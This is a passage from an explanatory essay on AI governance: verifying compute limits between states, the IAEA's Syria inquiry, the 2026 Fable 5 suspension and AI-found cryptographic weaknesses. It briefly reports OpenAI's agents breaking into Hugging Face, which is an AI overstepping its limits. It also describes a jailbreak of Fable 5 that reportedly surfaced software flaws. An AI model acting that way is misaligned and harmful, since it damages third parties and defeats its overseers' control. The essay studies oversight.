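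A larger fine would let the inspector visit less often, but it would not change the 2%, which depends only on the inspector's costs and benefits. A regulator can avoid this problem by publicly committing to a fixed inspection rate, high enough that breaking the rule is never worthwhile, and keeping to it even when inspections find nothing.

Several of the game's assumptions are doubtful for AI. It treats the chance of being caught as independent of the penalty, but much of the evidence comes from the developer's own logs, and a developer facing a larger penalty may keep fewer of them. Suppose the gain from breaking the rule (G) is $10 million, the penalty (L) is $90 million and the chance of being caught is 12%. Breaking the rule doesn't pay, because 12% is above the threshold of 10%. Raising the penalty to $190 million lowers the threshold to 5%, but if the developer responds by keeping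 fewer logs and the chance of being caught drops to 4%, breaking the rule now pays. Harsher penalties therefore work better alongside a duty to keep records, with a separate penalty for failing to keep them.

The gain is also hard to estimate. A developer that believes it is in a close race may value a few weeks' lead at billions of dollars, and no realistic fine would then deter it.

Finally, the game assumes that somebody decides to break the rule, but nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. A developer can decide how much to spend on preventing such accidents, and it keeps any savings whether or not an accident happens. Suppose leaving out a safeguard saves $1 million and creates a 5% chance of an accident, and investigators would trace half of such accidents to the developer. The developer then has only a 2.5% chance of being held responsible, so it would have to expect being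 held responsible to cost more than $40 million before the safeguard was worth buying.

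## Verifying an agreement between states

A regulator can demand a developer's records and fine it for withholding them, but no state has that power over another. If the United States and China agreed to limit how they train AI models, each would have to check for itself that the other was complying, because a state that complied alone might fall behind.

Two long reports, one by Baker and colleagues and one by Scher and Thiergart, describe how states could verify an agreement. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for months. Checking smaller projects could intrude on ordinary businesses and even home computers.

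### Checking a limit on training compute

If two rival states agree that nobody on their territory will train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, they also have to agree on which chips the agreement covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce such agreements, covers specialised AI chips and leaves open whether ordinary graphics chips could be used to break the rules.

Each state would first declare the locations and past uses of its large computing clusters, including privately owned ones. The uses are more sensitive than the locations, because a full account of a training run includes the model's weights, data and code. States would therefore submit that account in a form that the other side could check without reading it.

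Next, inspectors check the chips a state has declared. They visit its data centers, look for a random sample of those chips and install cameras. If a site had secretly sent away 5% of its chips, inspectors who looked for 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Scher and Thiergart point out that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. Older chips are a bigger problem because millions were already in use before anyone tried to track them centrally.

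The inspectors then have to find out what the chips did. Baker and colleagues propose "compute accounting", which means matching nearly all of the available chip time to permitted work. The chip in the earlier examples performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day during training, so a run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 29 million chip-days. A million chips provide 365 million chip-days a year. A prohibited run could fit into 8% of that time, so the inspectors must account for more than 92% of it.

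To verify an agreement, states could re-run random segments of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results roughly match. Power meters could show whether the chips had done more work than the state declared. Both methods have margins of error, which matter more as a state acquires more chips, because the prohibited run would take a smaller share of their time. With two million chips, it would need only 4% of the year's chip time.

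Scher and Thiergart describe another option that requires no access to code. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates of about two terabytes each, uncompressed, for a model with a trillion parameters, while chips that answer customers' questions mostly send out text. If inspectors gave a group of 128 chips fast connections to each other and a slow connection to the outside, the group could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run.

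Suppose the inspectors cannot explain 10% of the chip time. That is enough for a prohibited run but does not prove that one took place. Baker and colleagues suggest that the other state first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, demand more intrusive checks there, demand a temporary halt, and finally impose partial penalties. The agreement could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation.

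If a company broke the limit, the other state would want to know whether the company's government had approved. Baker and colleagues would expect governments to report violations on their own territory, and would treat a failure to report as a sign of complicity. This seems too harsh on a government that didn't notice the violation, just as OpenAI did not notice for a week that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

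### The search for undeclared data centers

Inspectors can test a false declaration because they know which site to visit and which records to compare, and one clear contradiction can expose the lie. To find an undeclared data center, however, they would have to search a whole country, and finding nothing would not prove that none existed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" among the main challenges.

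Satellites and inspections of suspicious sites help, but Scher and Thiergart expect them to be reliable only for very large sites, perhaps those with more than 50,000 chips. Epoch AI's public database of data centers is far from complete, even though most owners are not trying to hide them.

Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track the chips. If factory records show that a state received 1,050,000 chips and inspectors can find only a million, 50,000 are missing. Some may have broken or been scrapped. But even if all of them were in one secret data center, they would take about 19 months to perform 10²⁷ operations. The other state would therefore know roughly how long it had to find them, even without knowing where they were.

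This reassurance depends on the accuracy of the factory records and the count of older chips. It also depends on other countries, since a company could rent chips abroad. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls to keep AI chips in countries that cooperate.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the possible checks into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could cover every part of verification, from checking declarations to finding hidden chips.

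| Layer | What it observes | Whom states must trust | Readiness | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data that each chip used | Chip designers and manufacturers | Existing features are probably hackable | Chips without secure features |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that pass between chips | Makers of the taps, which both sides inspect | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware | Data that the taps cannot reach or decrypt |
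| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Makers of the sensors; operators of the computers that re-run work | Several technical problems remain unsolved | Activity within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees choose to report | Employees to speak up; governments not to punish them | Usable with little preparation | Projects with a few loyal staff |
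| Interviews | Employees' answers and any contradictions | Interviewers to keep to agreed topics | Usable with little preparation | People who lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacked systems | The agency that collects the evidence | Already in use | Projects with strong security |

Taps and sensors detect nothing at sites that inspectors don't know about. To cover hidden chips, Baker and colleagues add other methods to these layers, such as tracking chips from manufacture to destruction. They also consider sealed servers that block prohibited work. Satellite images, financial audits and checks for hidden rooms would supplement the six layers, but none of these is strong enough to complete any part of the verification alone.

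Chip security features would give the most detailed evidence but require the most trust, because the United States would have to believe records from Chinese companies' chips and China would have to believe records from Nvidia's. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) traces some of China's suspicion to 2025, when Nvidia faced a rebuke after US lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Taps and sensors avoid some of this problem because they are simpler, and both sides can design them together and take them apart.

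Several sources of information are better than one because a state that wanted to cheat would choose the method least likely to be detected. Excellent power meters would be of little use if nobody was looking for hidden data centers. But, as with the three detectors in the earlier example, extra sources add little if they all miss the same violations. A whistleblower who knows about a secret site would therefore add more than another set of sensors at declared sites.

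People can also expose attempts to defeat the technical checks. A state that wanted a secret flaw in its chips would need engineers to design it and factory staff to build it, and any of them might reveal it. Developing AI models also takes many people. Published contributor lists contain 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini.

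Those models are from 2023 and 2024, and Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of people involved. METR has since found that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which makes this concern more pressing. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The second view is safer because nobody knows how many employees would report their own government to a rival.

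### Protecting secrets during the checks

Inspectors who want to repeat part of a training run need the code and data that a state most wants to keep from its rival. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small computing facility that both states secure against each other. The inspecting state supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the result. The inspected state controls the building and everything that leaves it, and might let out only the word "pass" or "fail".

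*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how such a facility could fit into a complete system. Network taps would record data at the data center, and the state would commit to those records before it knew which ones the inspectors would choose. The inspectors would then analyse a random sample in a facility with no outside connection. If they found something odd, a "fail" result would give them little idea of what to investigate. More detail would help them, but it could also reveal secrets.

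The states could also ask an international body to carry out inspections. It would have less reason to steal secrets than a rival state, but it would take time to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence agencies.

Cryptography might eventually reduce the need for a shared facility. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a particular reply without revealing the model's weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve needed about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model, and 94 times under the heaviest load. Proving every reply would take far too much computing, but proving one in a thousand, chosen at random afterward, would add only about 7% to 9%.

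FlashProve shows that a particular model answered a particular question. It doesn't show whether the other chips in the building were training something else, so it would be more useful for verifying a rule about which models companies may use than for verifying a limit on training.

### Time, cost and the 2026 prototypes

Scher and Thiergart assume that governments want an agreement about as strongly as the United States wanted to respond to the September 11 attacks, but that a state might still cheat and spend billions of dollars to avoid detection. They want checks that would make a prohibited training run take at least 100 times as long, so that a three-month run would take 25 years.

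Very little is ready by that standard. Scher and Thiergart wrote that states could begin physical inspections immediately, since these need access more than new technology. They thought secure location checks built into chips were at least two years away. A secure processor fitted beside existing chips might take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. If a full effort began in December 2026, the devices could be in place at the end of 2028 at the earliest.

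The cost of verification depends mainly on whether states have to replace their chips. Researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of several leading companies' hardware, and manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the physical chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding sensors to existing chips should be much cheaper, although the most precise version could need one sensor per chip. By comparison, the 2024 research grants for secure devices that work alongside AI chips totaled $4.1 million.

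Since then, small companies have begun to build and test some of the equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to H100 servers so that a government-funded team can try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which makes the test much more informative than a demonstration by the manufacturer. However, these projects cover only a few racks, far less than a data center with 100,000 chips.

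Nvidia is also preparing to verify the location of chips at specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) says the company has given no start date, and that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building. A treaty would also need a system that didn't depend on trusting an American company.

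Ansari found in April 2026 that treaty proposals still depended on technology that did not exist at the necessary standard, such as reliable meters on chips. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), by the blogger David (in Somerville), reached a similar conclusion in December. David, who disclaims expertise, expects that an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers reopen for permitted work. This suggests that states could make an agreement without these tools but would have to give up much more to keep it.

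### What governments have said and done

In June 2026 the US government held that verification tools were not mature enough to support a treaty, according to Free Times. The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* lists the planned safety talks among the main results of the May summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* reports that in September the two sides agreed to open a dialogue on AI, and that the United States proposed that they notify each other of certain AI-related security incidents. Notification would be much easier to agree on than a limit on training, because neither side would have to accept inspectors.

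Both governments would also need enough power over their own companies to make an accurate declaration. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but the rules don't give outside evaluators a continuing role inside developers. In the United States, the voluntary September accord says only that companies "should" adopt controls and audits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticises that wording. Under such an accord, the US government could hardly promise China a complete account of American training runs.

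Pressure to develop the tools is growing outside government. On July 28, leading figures at the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the automated development of AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend speeding up verification research even though they are unsure a slowdown would be worthwhile. American and Chinese experts have also worked on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) call for joint research that both countries can trust and note that the available methods vary in maturity.

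### Could verification work for long enough?

Skeptics can argue that better algorithms would undermine a treaty's compute limit just as they undermine a domestic threshold. If the states halved their limit each year to keep up, while the number of chips doubled each year, the share of chip time needed for a prohibited run would fall from 8% to 2% after one year and 0.5% after two. Power meters would soon be far too imprecise to detect such a run.

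Baker and colleagues largely accept this. They see verification as a way to study the newest models and prepare defences before the same abilities spread, and don't expect it to keep a particular ability out of reach forever. States could gain more time by limiting chip production or the research that improves algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready, and Scher acknowledges that others may prove undesirable. Searching researchers' offices would be far more intrusive than measuring a data center's electricity use.

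Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could together reach the limit in about 290 days if they could train one model efficiently, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers. Tracking chips from the factory would still work, because it doesn't depend on the size of the data center. A project spread over many sites would also involve more people who might report it. But if a model could be trained on thousands of ordinary computers instead of specialised chips, the first three layers would fail and states would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

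Technology can do less about the lack of political will. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that each improvement in verification can make another problem worse. More access gives inspectors more assurance but exposes more secrets. If states restrict access to protect those secrets, some doubt remains, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis makes this worse because it lets inspectors infer more from the same records.

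Some people would oppose the monitoring itself. Under a proposal called Plan A, chip factories, buyers and data centers would register and accept inspections. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers that the United States already regulates some prescription drugs in much the same way. The comparison works for the registers and inspections, but the plan would also eventually let either China or the United States halt the chips' work at any time, and drug regulation gives no foreign government a similar power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any halt, which would reduce the danger of sabotage but make a real violation harder to stop.

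Supporters of verification reply that political will can appear suddenly after a disaster or a near miss, and that governments will then need tools that already work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early so that states can quickly close the gaps when they want to. This is a strong argument for research and trial inspections, which cost little compared with replacing millions of chips. But *Proving the Negative* points out that a state that expected to win a lasting advantage by getting ahead would have little reason to accept monitoring, however good the tools were.

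## Settling disputes over evidence

If inspectors accused a state of breaking an AI treaty, the state would probably deny it. It might dispute the facts, for example by claiming that the chips were running a model for customers, not training one. It might admit what the chips did but argue that refining an existing model doesn't count towards the limit on training. Or it might reject the inspectors' right to decide.

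More evidence can settle disputes over facts, as when OpenAI's records corrected Hugging Face's guess about the agents' motive, but not disputes over what a rule means. Those need someone with the authority to interpret the rule. The parties should choose that person or body before anyone makes an accusation, because afterwards each side will want a judge who favours it.

An accuser can make a dispute worse by keeping its evidence secret. In one case in Syria, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had to deal with a denial, intelligence from other states and an argument about its powers.

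### Correct and complete declarations

States that have promised not to build nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a state declares one store containing 100 kilograms of uranium. Inspectors can visit the store and weigh the uranium. If the state has a second, undeclared store, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

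It is much harder to check whether a declaration is complete than whether it is accurate. To find undeclared data centers, inspectors may have to rely on purchase records or other states' intelligence, which the accused state is more likely to dispute. A regulator faces the same difficulty when a developer truthfully reports three incidents but omits a fourth.

In 2011, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, asked Syria to accept the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. According to *IAEA Board of Governors Conclude June Meeting* (Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire, 2011), the purpose was to let the agency give assurances about the correctness and completeness of Syria's declarations.

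### The inquiry at Dair Alzour

On September 6, 2007, Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria. The IAEA received no information about it until April 2008, when it learned of an allegation that the building had been a nuclear reactor not yet in operation. By then, Syria had removed much of the equipment and buried what was left.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) describes the first months of the inquiry. The agency wrote to Syria on May 2, and its inspectors visited the site on June 23. Syria let them into every remaining building and allowed them to take samples, but gave them no documents about the destroyed one. Syria did not agree to visits to three other locations that some states had linked to the site. After the agency asked for access, satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers at those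 locations.

Syria maintained that the building was military and unrelated to nuclear work. The IAEA compared Syria's explanations with its own evidence and set out most of the results in its 2011 report of the same title.

| Evidence | Syria's explanation | The agency's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Processed uranium particles in the inspectors' samples | They came from Israel's missiles | Low probability |
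| Pumps that could cool a 25-megawatt reactor | They supplied a water treatment plant about 5 km away | Before the bombing, the system had no connection to that plant |
| Other states' images of the building | It had a missile-related purpose | The layout matched a reactor and was unlikely to suit missiles |
| Large purchases of barite, a mineral that helps concrete block radiation | It was for hospital radiotherapy rooms | Shipping papers gave a different use; a nuclear purpose remained possible |

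The agency doubted the missile explanation because the particles' composition and shape did not match uranium munitions, as IAEA (2009) explains.

The agency had to rely on other states for much of its evidence about the building's interior because no high-resolution commercial images existed for the days just after the bombing. It later bought a radar image from then, which was consistent with the states' images as far as its resolution allowed. The samples and the pumps gave the agency evidence that didn't depend on any state's intelligence service. Even a reader who distrusted the states' photographs could see that the pumps supplied more cooling water than a missile building would seem to need.

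The agency also tried to let Syria answer the secret evidence. In 2008, it couldn't show Syria the images other states had supplied without their permission. By the following year, it had offered to share all its images, including those from other states, but Syria had declined, according to IAEA (2009). That refusal weakened any complaint that Syria couldn't answer evidence it hadn't seen.

Syria argued that it owed the agency no further information because the sites were military. This was a dispute about the rule, and the agency replied that its agreement with Syria contained no military exception. The agency repeatedly offered arrangements that would protect sensitive information while Syria provided evidence for its account. For example, inspectors might have sampled the debris at a neutral place without entering a missile facility. Syria did not accept these offers.

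### Confidence, dissent and correction

In November 2008, the agency wrote that it could not rule out a non-nuclear purpose for the building. By May 2011, it had concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Yukiya Amano, the agency's head, said Syria had had "ample time" to cooperate and that the agency had enough information to decide without Syria's help, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

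The agency's 2011 report explains that absolute proof of compliance or non-compliance is impossible and that inspectors must draw reasonable inferences from all the available information. The report does not assess the three other locations, because the agency knew too little about them. This restraint makes the finding about the bombed building more credible. A numerical probability would have been clearer than "very likely", although it could have suggested more precision than the evidence supported.

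Publishing the accused party's objections also helps readers judge a finding. The 2008 report quotes Syria's point that one sample contained three uranium particles while four others from within 30 metres contained none. A scientist who thought this important could investigate it. Experts inside an investigating body should be able to publish their disagreements too. Members of the NTSB, the US accident investigator, can attach dissenting statements to its reports.

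An investigator should also tell readers when a suspicion has weakened. At a small research reactor elsewhere in Syria, inspectors found uranium particles that did not match Syria's declared stock. Tests failed to support Syria's first explanation. Syria then admitted to unreported experiments with uranium from a plant at Homs, and let inspectors take samples at the plant in April 2011. The results were consistent with the new explanation, so the agency returned the matter to routine inspection. It announced this in the same report that found against Syria on Dair Alzour, showing that cooperation could help an accused state.

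### Who makes the judgment

Staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that a building in Syria was very likely a reactor. On June 9, 2011, the agency's Board found that Syria had therefore broken its safeguards agreement, and referred the case to the UN Security Council. Leaving the technical finding to staff and the legal decision to the Board lets a government accept the finding while opposing the penalty.

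The CTBTO, the organization set up to monitor the 1996 nuclear test ban, runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect shock waves, sound and radioactive particles, and sends the data and its analysis to member states. Its staff can report that a tremor resembled an explosion, but each state judges for itself whether it was a nuclear test. The treaty has never entered into force. If it does, a state will be able to demand that another provide an explanation within 48 hours, and a site inspection will need 30 of the 51 votes on the organization's executive council.

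Under this arrangement, no state can block a finding by pressuring the organization's staff, and every member can check the data. But states with few experts may have to trust an ally's interpretation, and if two states read the same data differently, no common body can settle the disagreement.

The CTBTO's approach would work for AI evidence that many parties can safely see, such as satellite images of data centers. It is much less suitable for training records or agents' logs, which a developer would not want to send to dozens of governments. An IAEA-style body that examines those records in confidence and publishes a conclusion seems more practical, as long as states trust its staff.

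### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public. Three days later, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the jailbreak had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

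Other accounts of the jailbreak were more alarming. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that another US company had warned officials of a bypass that could be used to find unknown flaws and write working attack code. Reuters later saw the letter, which cited a different danger. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models.

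Anthropic's reply about the jailbreak does not answer the concern about foreign spies. Outsiders can't tell whether officials had intelligence they couldn't share or had little beyond the jailbreak report.

The two sides could have tested their conflicting factual claims about the jailbreak. Government evaluators in the United States and Britain, who had examined Fable's safeguards before its release, could have tried the jailbreak on Fable and then given the same tasks to other public models. If Fable did no better than the others, the jailbreak alone would have been a poor reason to single it out.

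Anthropic also kept Fable customers' data for 30 days, and the model had been public for only three days. Unless some customer use left no record, the company could have searched all use of the model since its release for signs of the bypass. An order to preserve the records beyond 30 days would have kept them available to an outside reviewer.

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved Fable 5 for release. If so, officials reversed their judgment within days and should have explained what changed. They could have given a confidential explanation to a reviewer with a security clearance and a shorter one to Anthropic. The company would then have known which allegation to answer, without necessarily learning who made it.

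Better evidence about the jailbreak would not have settled whether the order was lawful. Lutnick relied on a 2018 export control law, but export specialists doubted that letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export. The order also raised the question of who should judge such evidence. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, similarly called for a "clear, rules-based process" in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*.

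LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the decision by saying that national security matters more than a company's revenue and valuation. Her argument doesn't show that this model was dangerous, though few people would dispute the principle. An independent reviewer would have been especially useful because the government had already blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute over military uses of its models.

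Anthropic's staff and officials met almost every day after the order. On June 26, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The second letter did not address Fable 5, the model at the centre of the jailbreak dispute.

### The December 2026 cryptographic weaknesses

On December 2, the US National Security Agency announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." He would not name the algorithms and said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

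On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Britain's confirmation makes it much harder to dismiss the announcement as marketing, because the NCSC has its own experts and does not sell AI models. But Whitehouse's reported remarks don't show how the NCSC checked the discovery. Britain has provided a second check if the NCSC's mathematicians worked through the method, but has mostly repeated the first if they relied on the NSA's assessment. LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare,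 also vouched for the seriousness of the matter after a briefing, though he could have been repeating the same evidence.

The NSA said the weaknesses posed a "significant threat", while a joint statement by the NSA and two other US bodies found no "immediate and widespread threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presents this as a disagreement but quotes Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, who thinks the statements answer different questions. An attacker might be unable to read a message today but could store it and decrypt it years later, which fits both statements. The agencies could have prevented the confusion by giving separate estimates for attacks now and attacks in, say, five years.

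They could also have let outside specialists examine the findings in confidence. Anthropic had done something similar with separate research on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the new standards designed to resist quantum computers. It shared the research privately with cryptographers in November and published it on November 30. A group of 21 leading cryptographers judged that the method "falls far short" of breaking those standards, according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*.

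But this private review began badly. CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic* describes how an Anthropic employee posted a 283-page paper in a workshop's chat channel on November 15 and asked members to share it only with close collaborators. Rumours spread that Anthropic had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, and boards demanded to know whether their companies were safe. A short public notice that named the kind of cryptography involved and gave a date for the full results might have prevented much of the alarm.

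A zero-knowledge proof could in principle confirm a discovery without revealing the method. Google tried this in March 2026, when it announced a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break a common form of encryption. Babbush and colleagues explain in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) that they withheld the design because the vulnerable systems would be hard to fix. Their proof showed that a secret design of a stated size gave correct answers on about 9,000 random inputs.

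In April, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) showed that the checking software also accepted false claims. The security firm wrote a design that used almost six million operations of a particularly resource-intensive type, then exploited a bug so that the software counted none of them. The resulting proof passed Google's check. Google repaired the software, and the bug did not invalidate its scientific claims.

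Ivezic (2026) reports in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that a French researcher matched Google's secret design within about two months. Craig Gidney, who designed the original at Google, concluded that the company should have published openly, partly because knowing a problem has a solution makes it easier to solve.

The same could happen with the December weaknesses, though by not naming the algorithms, the companies gave rivals less to work with than Google did. Governments should therefore assume that secrecy has given them some time to replace vulnerable systems, but possibly only months.

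### Acting before the evidence is settled

A government can reasonably act on weak evidence if acting costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. Suppose that suspending a model for a week costs $50 million, and that leaving it available would cause $1 billion of damage if the danger is real. The suspension is worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the danger is real, since 5% of $1 billion is $50 million.

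This assumes that the suspension would prevent all the damage. If attackers could switch to another model and still cause 90% of it, the suspension would save only $100 million, and the chance would have to be above 50%. Anthropic's claim that other models could find the same flaws therefore mattered even if the jailbreak was real.

The advice in December needed less certainty because organisations already had to move to the new cryptographic standards eventually, so a false alarm would mainly mean the extra expense of hurrying. The NCSC kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems move by the end of 2030. But if the warning was right and organisations ignored it, they could not make stolen messages secret again.

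Waiting can also destroy evidence. The IAEA complained that states told it about Dair Alzour too late and that Israel used force before inspectors could establish the facts. Inspectors could have looked inside the building if they had arrived before the bombing. Israel might reply that Syria could have used the warning to hide equipment or finish the reactor. After the bombing, the agency could take three years to reach its finding because the building no longer posed a danger, but a regulator can't wait that long when a model is in daily use.

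A law could let officials suspend a model immediately but make the order expire after seven days unless an independent panel renewed it. The panel would see the secret evidence, hear the developer's reply and publish its level of confidence, along with any dissent. This would have forced a decision on Fable 5 by June 19. The panel would need people with both security clearances and AI expertise, who are scarce. An intelligence agency might also drop a good case rather than reveal its source to the panel, so the law would have to let the agency describe some evidence without identifying the source. The panel could then give that evidence less weight.
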